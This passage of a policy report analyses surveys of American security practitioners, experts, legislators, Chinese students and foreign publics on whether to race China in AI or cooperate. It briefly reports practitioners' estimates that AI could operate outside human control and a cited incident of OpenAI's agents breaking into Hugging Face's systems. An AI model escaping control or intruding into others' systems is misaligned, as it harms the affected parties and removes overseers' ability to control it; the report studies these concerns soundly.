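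In 2018, 39% of Americans saw China's rise as a critical threat, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Poll* (2018) found the public less alarmed than the Trump White House. The share reached a record 58% in September 2023 (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2023) and had fallen by 2025. Cerny and Truex therefore ran their survey when public alarm was at its peak, and Lin and Ralston ran theirs not long before.

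The decline in alarm seems to have continued. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that more than half of Americans favored cooperation and engagement, including a growing number of Republicans. Exame's *57% dos americanos defendem cooperação e diálogo com a China, aponta pesquisa* (2026) ("57% of Americans favor cooperation and dialogue with China, poll finds") reports that the Council surveyed 2,156 adults in July. *'중국 10년전보다 더 존중받아', 미국인 57% 대중관계개선 필요* (최, 2026) ("57% of Americans see a need for better relations with China") adds that 40% preferred to limit China's power and 41% saw its territorial ambitions as a critical threat, down from 52% in 2022. The Council could not tell whether Americans now thought better of China or were reacting against Trump's policies, such as his tariffs.

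If elite opinion has not changed, the gap between policymakers and the public is now wider than Lin and Ralston measured. But elite opinion may have softened too, and no survey of leaders since 2024 is available to check.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Policymakers' greater alarm about China may extend to AI. In the American Compass survey, voters who held hawkish opinions on one of investment, chip sales and China's status as a rival tended to hold them on the others, and someone who sees ports in Africa as a security threat will probably see Chinese military AI as one. Lin and Ralston chose the Belt and Road Initiative partly because it has both civilian and military uses, and so does AI.

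AI also differs from infrastructure because it could harm both countries, whichever one leads. El Baz and Bach (2026) report in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* that half of Americans see AI as a critical threat to the country over the next decade, while 41% say the same of China's territorial ambitions. A policymaker who shares both fears might favor racing because of China or restraint because of AI. Questions about the Belt and Road Initiative or China in general cannot show which fear would matter more, so surveys that ask officials, specialists and legislators directly about AI are a better guide.

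Experts may also divide differently on AI. Security experts and East Asia experts disagreed on the Belt and Road Initiative, but much of the expertise on AI belongs to engineers and computer scientists, whom none of these surveys set out to reach. Lin and Ralston also did their fieldwork within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before most foreign policy professionals had reason to hold a firm opinion on advanced AI.

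The samples also leave out the people who now make policy on AI. Lin and Ralston's policymakers had served in administrations that ended by January 2021, few of Cerny and Truex's respondents were in government, and the Chicago Council's 2024 survey ended before Trump returned to office. His second administration has called AI a race and also agreed to talk to Beijing about its risks, so its officials' views could differ from those of any of these groups.

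The experiment on reassurance suggests only hypotheses about AI diplomacy. An offer to let inspectors into Chinese laboratories would be a costly signal, and think tank researchers might respond to it as they did to debt relief. A complaint from Beijing that American chip controls are unfair could harden public opinion, if people reacted as they did to Wang's claim of hypocrisy.

If, as the evidence of pressure suggests, moderates in Washington present themselves as hawks on China, then testimony to Congress, opinion articles and think tank reports will overstate how many officials and advisers want to race on AI. Anonymous surveys should give a more accurate count if doves are as likely as hawks to answer them.

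## What security officials, AI experts and legislators say about racing and cooperating

Few surveys have asked influential Americans about AI itself, and the two newest relied on volunteers from their organisers' networks. The results still deserve close attention because officials and their advisers have more say over the rivalry with China than the average voter.

### The national security practitioners

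*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute invited 350 people, and 111 completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the federal government, for a median of ten years. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

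The institute recruited through professional contacts and asked participants to suggest others. The researchers acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the survey, and practitioners who share its concerns about advanced AI may have been more willing to answer. The researchers do not report respondents' party, though policymakers' views of China differed greatly by party in Lin and Ralston's survey.

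Events since the survey may also have changed opinion. It closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to the lead researcher, who is quoted in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

### Speed, safety and loss of control

When the institute asked respondents to choose between fast development and safety, 38% chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% leaned towards speed or strongly prioritised it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed towards caution. But with 111 respondents, the margin of error on the three-point gap is nearly 15 points, even if we treat the sample as random, so the group was effectively evenly divided. More respondents strongly prioritised safety (12%)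 than speed (2%).

The practitioners worried more about losing control of their own side's systems than about falling behind. AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command ranked first among their concerns about AI in the military, and 62% put it in their top three. Lethal systems that act without human authorisation ranked second, and rivals' AI eroding American technological superiority ranked third. Only 10% wanted the government to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are racing to build.

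They also thought a loss of control was quite possible. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology has publicised this result inaccurately. Its press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) claims that 33% of respondents expected such a loss of control. According to Mauro, the lead researcher said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen. But a median of 33% means that at least half of them put the chance at 33% or lower.

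The institute's best-known finding compares how likely each person thought AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 with how much catastrophic risk they thought society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. According to the press release, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. But only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people, or 31% of everyone surveyed. Nine of the 34 put the risk and the limit in the same range, and some of them may have thought the risk slightly below their limit. The other 25 or so, 45% of the 56, clearly thought the risk too high.

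The question is closer than most to the choice that divides supporters and opponents of racing, because respondents had to weigh the risk of a disaster against the benefits of a lead. The largest group, 35%, would accept a risk of less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

Such estimates matter under the mixed view described at the start of this report. Suppose China's chance of leading stays at 20%, and let *d* be the chance of a disaster if America races. On the invented numbers used there, racing is worth 5(0.8 − *d*) − 0.6 − 10*d*, or 3.4 − 15*d*, to the United States. A reliable agreement is worth 3, so it is better once *d* exceeds about 2.7%. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more, and many others chose between 1% and 5%, a range that includes this threshold.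 The comparison is loose because the institute did not ask how far racing would raise the risk, but it shows how practitioners who agree about China could still disagree about racing.

### What the practitioners say about China

A majority (54%) thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% thought it would reduce the risk and 27% were uncertain. Most of the rest said the effect would depend on factors such as which country was ahead.

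In the survey, 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue agreements to control AI-enabled weapons, and 10% did not. Most of the 14 people who answered "other" gave qualified support, typically because they doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Similarly, only 44% of respondents rated international coordination as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, the lowest figure for any approach, compared with about three quarters for testing and evaluating models. In 2018, the public also wanted cooperation more than it expected cooperation to succeed.

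Almost everyone (96%) agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. When asked about military uses of AI that might worsen relations between countries, more than a third were extremely concerned by the lack of international norms. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that no one was extremely concerned by any other risk on the list. Among 111 people, that is so unlikely that it may be an error in the data or the chart, and the finding needs checking before anyone relies on it.

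The institute also invited open-ended comments, and lists "whether to race or restrain" among the points of disagreement. Some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others would move resources to arms control even if that made American systems less capable. When asked about opportunities, most wrote about preventing a conflict, which one respondent called "orders of magnitude cheaper than fighting one", while a vocal minority insisted on American primacy. The researchers don't give counts for these two camps.

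The institute reported no question about whether to slow down with China or negotiate with it directly. At the launch event, a Future of Life Institute official urged Washington to start detailed talks with Beijing on AI in weapons and cyber operations. The support for arms control is consistent with his recommendation, which was not a survey result.

The Pentagon's position is much clearer than the practitioners'. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, the department wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Nearly half of the survey respondents with government experience had worked at the Pentagon. Either many of them disagree with the strategy, or the respondents are more cautious than the people now in charge.

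### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a Council on Foreign Relations survey that collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. The Council emailed its own members and those of a global network of foreign policy institutes. Of the people who gave their details, 84% lived in North America, 41% were 65 or older and 1% were under 35. While 73% called themselves familiar with international relations, only 39% called themselves familiar with the technical side of AI.

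The Council asked experts to predict, on two sliding scales, whether two or three actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and whether the major countries would follow common rules or competing ones. More than 80% expected competing rules. They were divided on the number of actors, with 46% expecting a few and 54% expecting many, and only 10% placed themselves near the middle of that scale.

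These totals limit how many people could have expected each world. The last column of the table is an inference about what would follow for the United States and China.

| Expected world in 2035 | Share of experts | What a US-China agreement could do |
|---|---|---|
| Few builders, fragmented rules | At least 26% | Cover most of the advanced systems |
| Many builders, fragmented rules | At least 34% | Cover only some of them |
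| Common rules, with few or many builders | Under 20% | Support rules that other countries also follow |

Disagreement over how many actors will be able to build advanced AI affects the case for racing as well as the case for a deal. If dozens of countries and companies can soon build it, a national lead will not last long, and two governments cannot pause the technology by themselves. The experts differed by age, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting AI to stay in a few hands, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Brandt and Segal suggest that the underlying dispute is technical, about whether better AI will keep requiring ever more computing power and money.

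In a CFR survey of experts, 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate AI in fewer hands, and the same share thought it would fragment the rules further. The largest group thought a binding international agreement, if one ever came about, would most likely start with a deal between Washington and Beijing. Brandt and Segal call this "a dim prospect" in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, but that is their own judgement. The experts answered three months before Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI.

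The same summary claims that more than 70% see a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. In the full results, more than 70% thought that an accident, if it happened, would push countries towards common rules, and about as many thought a binding treaty would. They judged the effect of each event, so their answers do not show which they thought most likely to bring about change.

None of this shows how many of the experts favor racing. Someone who wants a treaty may still expect none, and someone who wants America to race may expect the rules to fragment because other countries will race too.

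### AI researchers and the public

AI researchers seemed less concerned than the public about managing competition with China, at least in 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each rated five issues, drawn at random from 13, by how important it was for technology companies and governments to "carefully manage" them over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

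The researchers rated "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" 1.77 on average, while the American public rated it 2.52 in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey. The researchers rated almost every other issue at about 2.5, so they were not simply scoring everything lower. About 200 of them would have rated this issue, which makes a gap of 0.75 very unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the gap may come from the wording. A researcher could believe that the dangers of competition are real but doubt that careful management by companies and governments can reduce them. The public sample was also American, while many of the researchers were not, but nationality explains little of the gap. Researchers with a first degree from the United States averaged 1.90, still well below the public. Those who had studied in China averaged 2.26, and those who had studied in Europe averaged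 1.59.

The figures are weak evidence of views on racing. A high score meant that someone wanted the risks of competition managed, which is closer to wanting cooperation than to wanting to win. The low score could come from researchers who think the rivalry is harmless, think nobody can stop it, or dislike the idea of a race altogether.

Researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73 out of 3, compared with 1.56 among the public. They trusted the United Nations more than the public did, at 1.74 versus 1.06. Most researchers (58%) also strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons. Researchers with these views are unlikely to want to join a national AI race.

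That survey is seven years old, and AI has since become a much larger industry. The best recent sign of opinion among developers is an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed by August 2026. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories are self-selected, so their number does not show what share of developers agree with them.

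### Local officials and state legislators

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of elected county, town and city officials before and after ChatGPT appeared. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% of 524 officials in spring 2022 to 74% of 504 a year later. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties.

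The officials were most uncertain about international questions. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict (26%) or the chance of a war between great powers (24%). Democratic officials were more supportive than Republican ones of subsidies for U.S. production of semiconductors and advanced AI hardware. Among voters, by contrast, Republicans care more about leading in AI. The difference may be because Republican officials objected to the subsidies and not to the goal.

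State legislators have more power over AI, and a field experiment tested what gets their attention by measuring how they behave in their ordinary work instead of asking for their opinions. In late 2021 the political scientists Schiff and Schiff, working with an AI think tank, emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* lists these among the main ways of presenting AI in American debate, along with the economy.

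The researchers then counted who clicked on links and who signed up for or attended an online seminar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. In an article reposted by The Living Library, the researchers give a single figure of about 30% for such stories rather than separate results, so readers can't tell from it whether competition drew more interest than ethics.

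These increases are proportional and may be small in absolute terms. For example, if 5% of offices had responded to the control email, a 30% increase would bring that to 6.5%. A click also shows interest, not necessarily agreement, and in many offices an aide probably did the clicking. Even if the competition emails clearly drew more clicks, that would show only that rivalry with China gets attention in legislators' offices.

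Legislatures with greater capacity also engaged much more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Campaigners on either side of the debate over racing could use both findings.

### How senators speak of China

Federal legislators discuss AI in public hearings, though what they say there may differ from what they would tell a pollster in private. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses included executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. Leach grouped their statements and the senators' replies into recurring themes, one of which she calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology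 that advances the country's values and interests.

The speakers she quotes use China to make at least three different arguments. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, said China was insisting that its AI reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and he wanted American AI to strengthen "open markets, open societies, and democracy". The chief executive of a company that detects faked media warned senators against copying China's state-led regulation. The chief scientist of Nvidia, which sells chips, asked the senators to balance national security and the danger of abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Only this last argument is about staying ahead.

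Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, dismissed a pause in AI development, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen". In the passage Leach quotes, his reason was a "gold rush" in which companies were competing without rules, rather than fear of China, so he doubted that anyone could stop the companies. He did not say whether he would want a pause if one were possible.

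Leach is openly critical of the industry and wants to show its influence over how senators understand AI. She picks representative quotations and does not count how often each theme came up, so her analysis can show that senators talked this way but not how many. The senators she quotes are Democrats, and Republican voters and policymakers tend to be more hawkish on China. The hearings also ended before Trump returned to office.

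Another reason speeches are a poor guide to private belief is that senators may feel the same pressure to sound tough that Cerny and Truex found among foreign policy professionals.

In July 2026, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would bind the United States whatever China did. The committee left out a proposal to also keep AI out of nuclear targeting, which suggests that its members more readily accept limits that they think sacrifice little military advantage.

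Congressional staff, who draft bills and brief members, are hard to study from these surveys. About 16 of the Institute for Security and Technology's respondents had worked in or for Congress, and the Chicago Council's 2024 survey of leaders reached only about twice as many staff. A group of 16 has a margin of error of about 25 points, so even a separate figure for them would be of little use. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* draws on answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states, but it is about how AI policy becomes partisan.

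### Whether elites are more inclined to race than voters

The table compares these groups with the public on the most similar questions. In every row, the groups' questions were worded differently, so only large gaps deserve attention.

| Subject | Elite group | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or safety | Security practitioners, 2026: 29% speed, 32% safety, 38% balanced | Gallup, 2025: 9% speed, 80% safety rules; Rasmussen, 2026: 33% and 43% |
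| Limits on AI weapons | Security practitioners, 2026: 61% want arms control agreements | University of Maryland: 74% want a treaty banning autonomous weapons |
| Trust in the US military on AI, from 0 to 3 | AI researchers working in the US, 2019: 0.73 | 2018: 1.56 |

Security practitioners seem more willing than most voters to accept faster AI development. Even if everyone who answered "balanced" had chosen safety instead, the total for safety would have been 70%, below the 80% in Gallup's poll. The survey probably attracted practitioners who worry about AI, in which case their colleagues are probably keener on speed than these figures suggest.

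The wording could still explain the difference. Rasmussen's question mentioned a Chinese lead and Gallup's did not, and people who have spent ten years in national security need no reminder about China. Rasmussen's poll may therefore be the fairer comparison, and by that comparison the two groups are similar, with 33% of voters and 29% of practitioners favoring speed.

AI researchers appear to lean the other way, since they distrust the military and have greater faith in international bodies, but that evidence dates from 2019. Local officials, like the public, want regulation, and many have no opinion about international conflict. The evidence on members of Congress is limited to speeches and a few votes, which do not show how many privately favor racing.

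The results therefore do not show that elites in general want to race and voters do not. It is plausible, though, that the officials now in charge favor speed more than voters or most security professionals do. The Pentagon's strategy and the president's resistance to a slowdown are both consistent with this. Testing it would require separate results for serving and former officials, but the Institute for Security and Technology's published figures combine the two groups.

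## Opinion in China and in third countries

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want it to be careful. People in China, the other contender, face the same choice, while most other countries are not competing for the lead. Opinion in China and these other countries can help show how much of the American pattern comes from being in the race.

### Students at two Chinese universities

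In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) wrote that publicly available survey data on Chinese views of AI is rare. To add some, they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024. They recruited the students through "Treehole", online platforms open only to each university's current students, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80).

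| Statement | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| Development of large AI systems should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 14% | 61% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% |

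The fourth row is the most relevant to the rivalry. Most of the 61% who disagreed with it probably thought that safe AI depends on the two countries working together. A student could also have disagreed because they thought AI would be dangerous whatever the two governments did, but few were that pessimistic, since 80% expected AI to do more good than harm.

The students may not have meant the same thing by "safe" as American advocates of a treaty do. While 60.7% thought safe AI needed cooperation, 63.7% rejected the idea that AI could threaten the human race, so at least 24% held both views. When Corvino and Li asked which risks concerned students most, surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first choices (27%). Only 35.2% supported a worldwide pause, so at least a quarter of the students thought cooperation was necessary but did not support a pause. They presumably took cooperation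 to mean something like shared rules.

Students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities, are a poor guide to what most Chinese people think. They are young, highly educated and live in Beijing, and both universities have prominent AI programmes. Corvino and Li warn against applying the results to the wider population. The students do not represent Chinese officials either, who are mostly decades older and have careers and information that students lack. Many of the students will go on to influential careers, but by the time they reach senior posts, both AI and their opinions may be very different.

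### Chinese and American answers on a pause

Corvino and Li modelled their survey most directly on a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll of American adults, so the two can be roughly compared. Among people who took a side, about 67% of the Americans and 45% of the Chinese students supported a pause.

Nationality may not explain all of the 22-point gap. The American poll took place a year earlier, when the open letter calling for a pause was still in the news. It also sampled adults of all ages, and younger Americans are less worried about AI than older ones, so American students would have been a better comparison group.

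The Chinese question also specified a worldwide pause, which most American questions do not. If people reject a pause because they fear the rival will continue, this wording should have raised support. It may have had the opposite effect in China. If the students believed that American models were ahead in 2024, they may have expected a worldwide pause to preserve that lead. Corvino and Li also mention observers who see Western alarm about AI as a possible attempt to hold back poorer countries.

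Optimism is a simpler explanation. In a 2022 Ipsos survey that Corvino and Li cite, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Rethink Priorities found that American optimists were especially likely to oppose a pause, and the same is probably true in China.

An earlier poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research group in Beijing, had similar results. It asked a Chinese sample about "pausing giant AI experiments". According to Corvino and Li, 27% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 6% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. If respondents could choose only one of these answers, about a third wanted some kind of pause, close to the students' 35%. Many more, 91%, wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in social services.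 Americans also prefer rules to a halt when polls offer both options.

### What Chinese respondents may hold back

People in an authoritarian state may give the answer they think the government wants. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but the students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, so a cautious student could have worried that someone would trace their answers.

Any such caution would probably have pushed several results in the direction Corvino and Li found. The party leadership treats AI as critical to "Chinese-style modernization", and Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. So a student who wanted to seem loyal would have supported government regulation and cooperation with the United States, and might have opposed a pause.

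The 85% support for regulation needn't reflect fear, however. A Harris-MITRE poll of November 2022, which Corvino and Li cite, found that 82% of American adults supported regulation. An American benchmark for the cooperation question is harder to find. The closest they mention is a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 59% of American voters supported, and 20% did not support, an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare. But those voters were judging an agreement, whereas the students were judging whether AI could be safe without cooperation.

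Researchers can reduce the problem with a list experiment. They show half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, and ask each person only how many they agree with. If the two halves agree with an average of 2.0 and 2.4 statements, about 40% agree with the sensitive one, and hardly anyone has revealed their own view of it. Corvino and Li instead asked their questions directly.

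The Chicago Council's survey in China and the nine-country study of military AI have broader samples of Chinese opinion, but neither shows whether Chinese citizens would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety if American companies did not slow down.

### Who leads, as people abroad see it

Respondents in 11 of the 15 countries that the British firm Public First polled for a 2026 report, including Britain, France and Canada, saw China as the leader in AI. The firm surveyed more than 18,000 people (Dahlkamp 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Politico). Only 23% of Germans thought the United States was dominant. Majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam saw the United States as the leader, as did just over half of Americans. The other countries polled were Poland, Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa (GZERO Media, *AI becomes a top global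 concern*).

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a "clear majority" for China in all 11 countries. Dahlkamp's weaker wording would also fit countries where China was only the most common answer.

Japan, India and Vietnam all have territorial disputes with China, so people there may be reluctant to credit it with the best technology. Their answers may reflect feelings about China as much as knowledge of AI. But Indonesians put China ahead, even though their government has a maritime dispute with Beijing.

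The American result conflicts with Pew Research Center's finding that far more Americans put China ahead than their own country. According to Futurism, Public First found that 51% of Americans put the United States ahead, 24% put China ahead and 25% did not know. Those figures add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents could not say the two countries were level, an option Pew offered. But removing that option should not have lowered China's share, which was 12 points below Pew's figure. The difference must therefore come from the samples or the rest of the wording. Comparisons between countries in Public First's poll are more reliable than any single percentage, since everyone presumably answered the same question.

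People who think China leads in AI do not necessarily want it to. According to The Next Web, people trusted AI models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which suggests that many put convenience above their doubts.

Pew Research Center surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries between February and May for *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026). A median of 43% across these countries trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. The Philippines was the only country where people trusted the United States more than either China or the EU.

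In 2025 Pew Research Center had asked the same questions in 25 other countries, and its report *How People Around the World View AI* found more trust in the EU than in the United States or China. The two surveys covered different countries, so they do not show that opinion moved towards China. However, Pew's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) reports that general views of China have improved and those of the United States have worsened across 20 countries surveyed every year since 2023.

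These attitudes carry over to AI. In Peru, 57% of people with a positive view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with a negative view. RAND made a similar argument about Americans' fear of a Chinese lead. Ghanaians, Peruvians and Colombians, however, trusted the United States and China about equally, and people who had heard more about AI often trusted all the foreign regulators more.

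### Pausing and falling behind in Europe and Canada

In September 2026 Public First ran another poll, for Politico, which allows a more direct comparison with the United States. The Ukrainian news site Irtafax (2026), in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* ("People want to slow down AI development"), reports that the firm surveyed more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

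Respondents chose whether AI development should pause, because AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, or continue, because it would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 31% to 40%. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about AI is spreading globally") first calls this a majority for a pause, but its other description, "about half", is more accurate.

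The American figure was within that six-point range, so Americans answered much like Canadians and Europeans when asked about a pause with no mention of other countries. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* ("The race for artificial intelligence is starting to frighten people"), adds that worry about the pace of development mostly crossed party lines in Europe and Canada, while political differences were more visible in the United States.

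Countries differ on whether falling behind is acceptable. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) ("Here is the survey") reports that 53% of Canadians and 53% of Britons would accept their country falling behind in the technology race in return for safety. In what seems to be the American part of the same poll, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Irtafax reports that almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not give up ground to other countries, even if keeping its advantage meant taking risks.

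The difference is not large, since 53% is barely a majority, and the reports differ on what people would get in return. Magyar Nemzet describes safety that could be guaranteed, while Digi24 describes a more responsible and safer approach. A guarantee offers people much more, so the English wording matters.

Support for testing AI is more widespread than support for a pause. In a UK government survey of nine countries, including the United States, the share of people who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore.

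### Why people outside the race may answer differently

A country that can't win the race would still suffer in an AI disaster. The table adds an American ally to the mixed view described at the start of this report, again using invented numbers.

| Outcome | Chance if America races | Value to the United States | Value to the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States leads | 60% | +5 | +2 |
| China leads | 20% | −3 | −1 |
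| An AI disaster harms everyone | 20% | −10 | −10 |
| Average result of racing | | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| An agreement keeps the two level | | +3 | +2 |

The United States and the ally should both prefer the agreement here. If the chance of disaster is only 2%, as in the earlier example, racing becomes slightly better than the agreement for the United States but is worth only about 1.2 to the ally. The ally prefers the agreement even if there is no chance of disaster, because an American lead gives it no more than a level contest would. An ally that depended heavily on American military protection might value an American lead as much as Americans do, in which case its citizens should answer like Americans.

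A country that is already behind also has less to lose by falling further behind. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* quotes Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, who thinks Britain has little chance of competing with the United States and China in developing AI and should aim to lead in using it. A Briton who agrees with him gives up very little by accepting slower development at home, so the same question involves a larger sacrifice for an American.

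European leaders seem to think that falling behind in AI matters. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has supported calls for restraint and invited the leading laboratories to talks. But the EU has spent much of the past year trying to catch up, including by investing billions in computing power. Mistral in France is almost its only developer of advanced models.

Being outside the race doesn't explain every difference in opinion between countries. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey by the polling firm Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. In it, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. The article suggests that continental Europeans are calmer partly because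 Europe is not leading the race and has seen fewer of its downsides, such as giant data centres. But Britain and Canada are not leading either. Britain's answers were close to America's, and Canada and the United States were the most pessimistic of Public First's 15 countries. A shared language and shared news may matter more than a country's place in the race.

A country's wealth may also affect opinion. In Public First's 15-country poll, Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several international surveys, also describes people in Southeast Asia as consistently the most optimistic, and those in North America and Europe as more sceptical. People who expect AI to make their country richer have more to lose from a pause, whichever country is ahead in AI.

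Many Europeans are undecided about AI. In Mandate's survey, 41% to 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or "don't know" when asked about AI's merits. A campaign for or against a slowdown might sway them more easily than it would Americans, who hear about AI and China far more often.

None of the European questions described here measures what people think the United States should do. A Briton who accepts Britain falling behind may want America to stay ahead of China, or may want both powers to stop. A pollster could find out by asking Europeans whether American companies should slow down if that meant China took the lead, and whether they should slow down if China did too.
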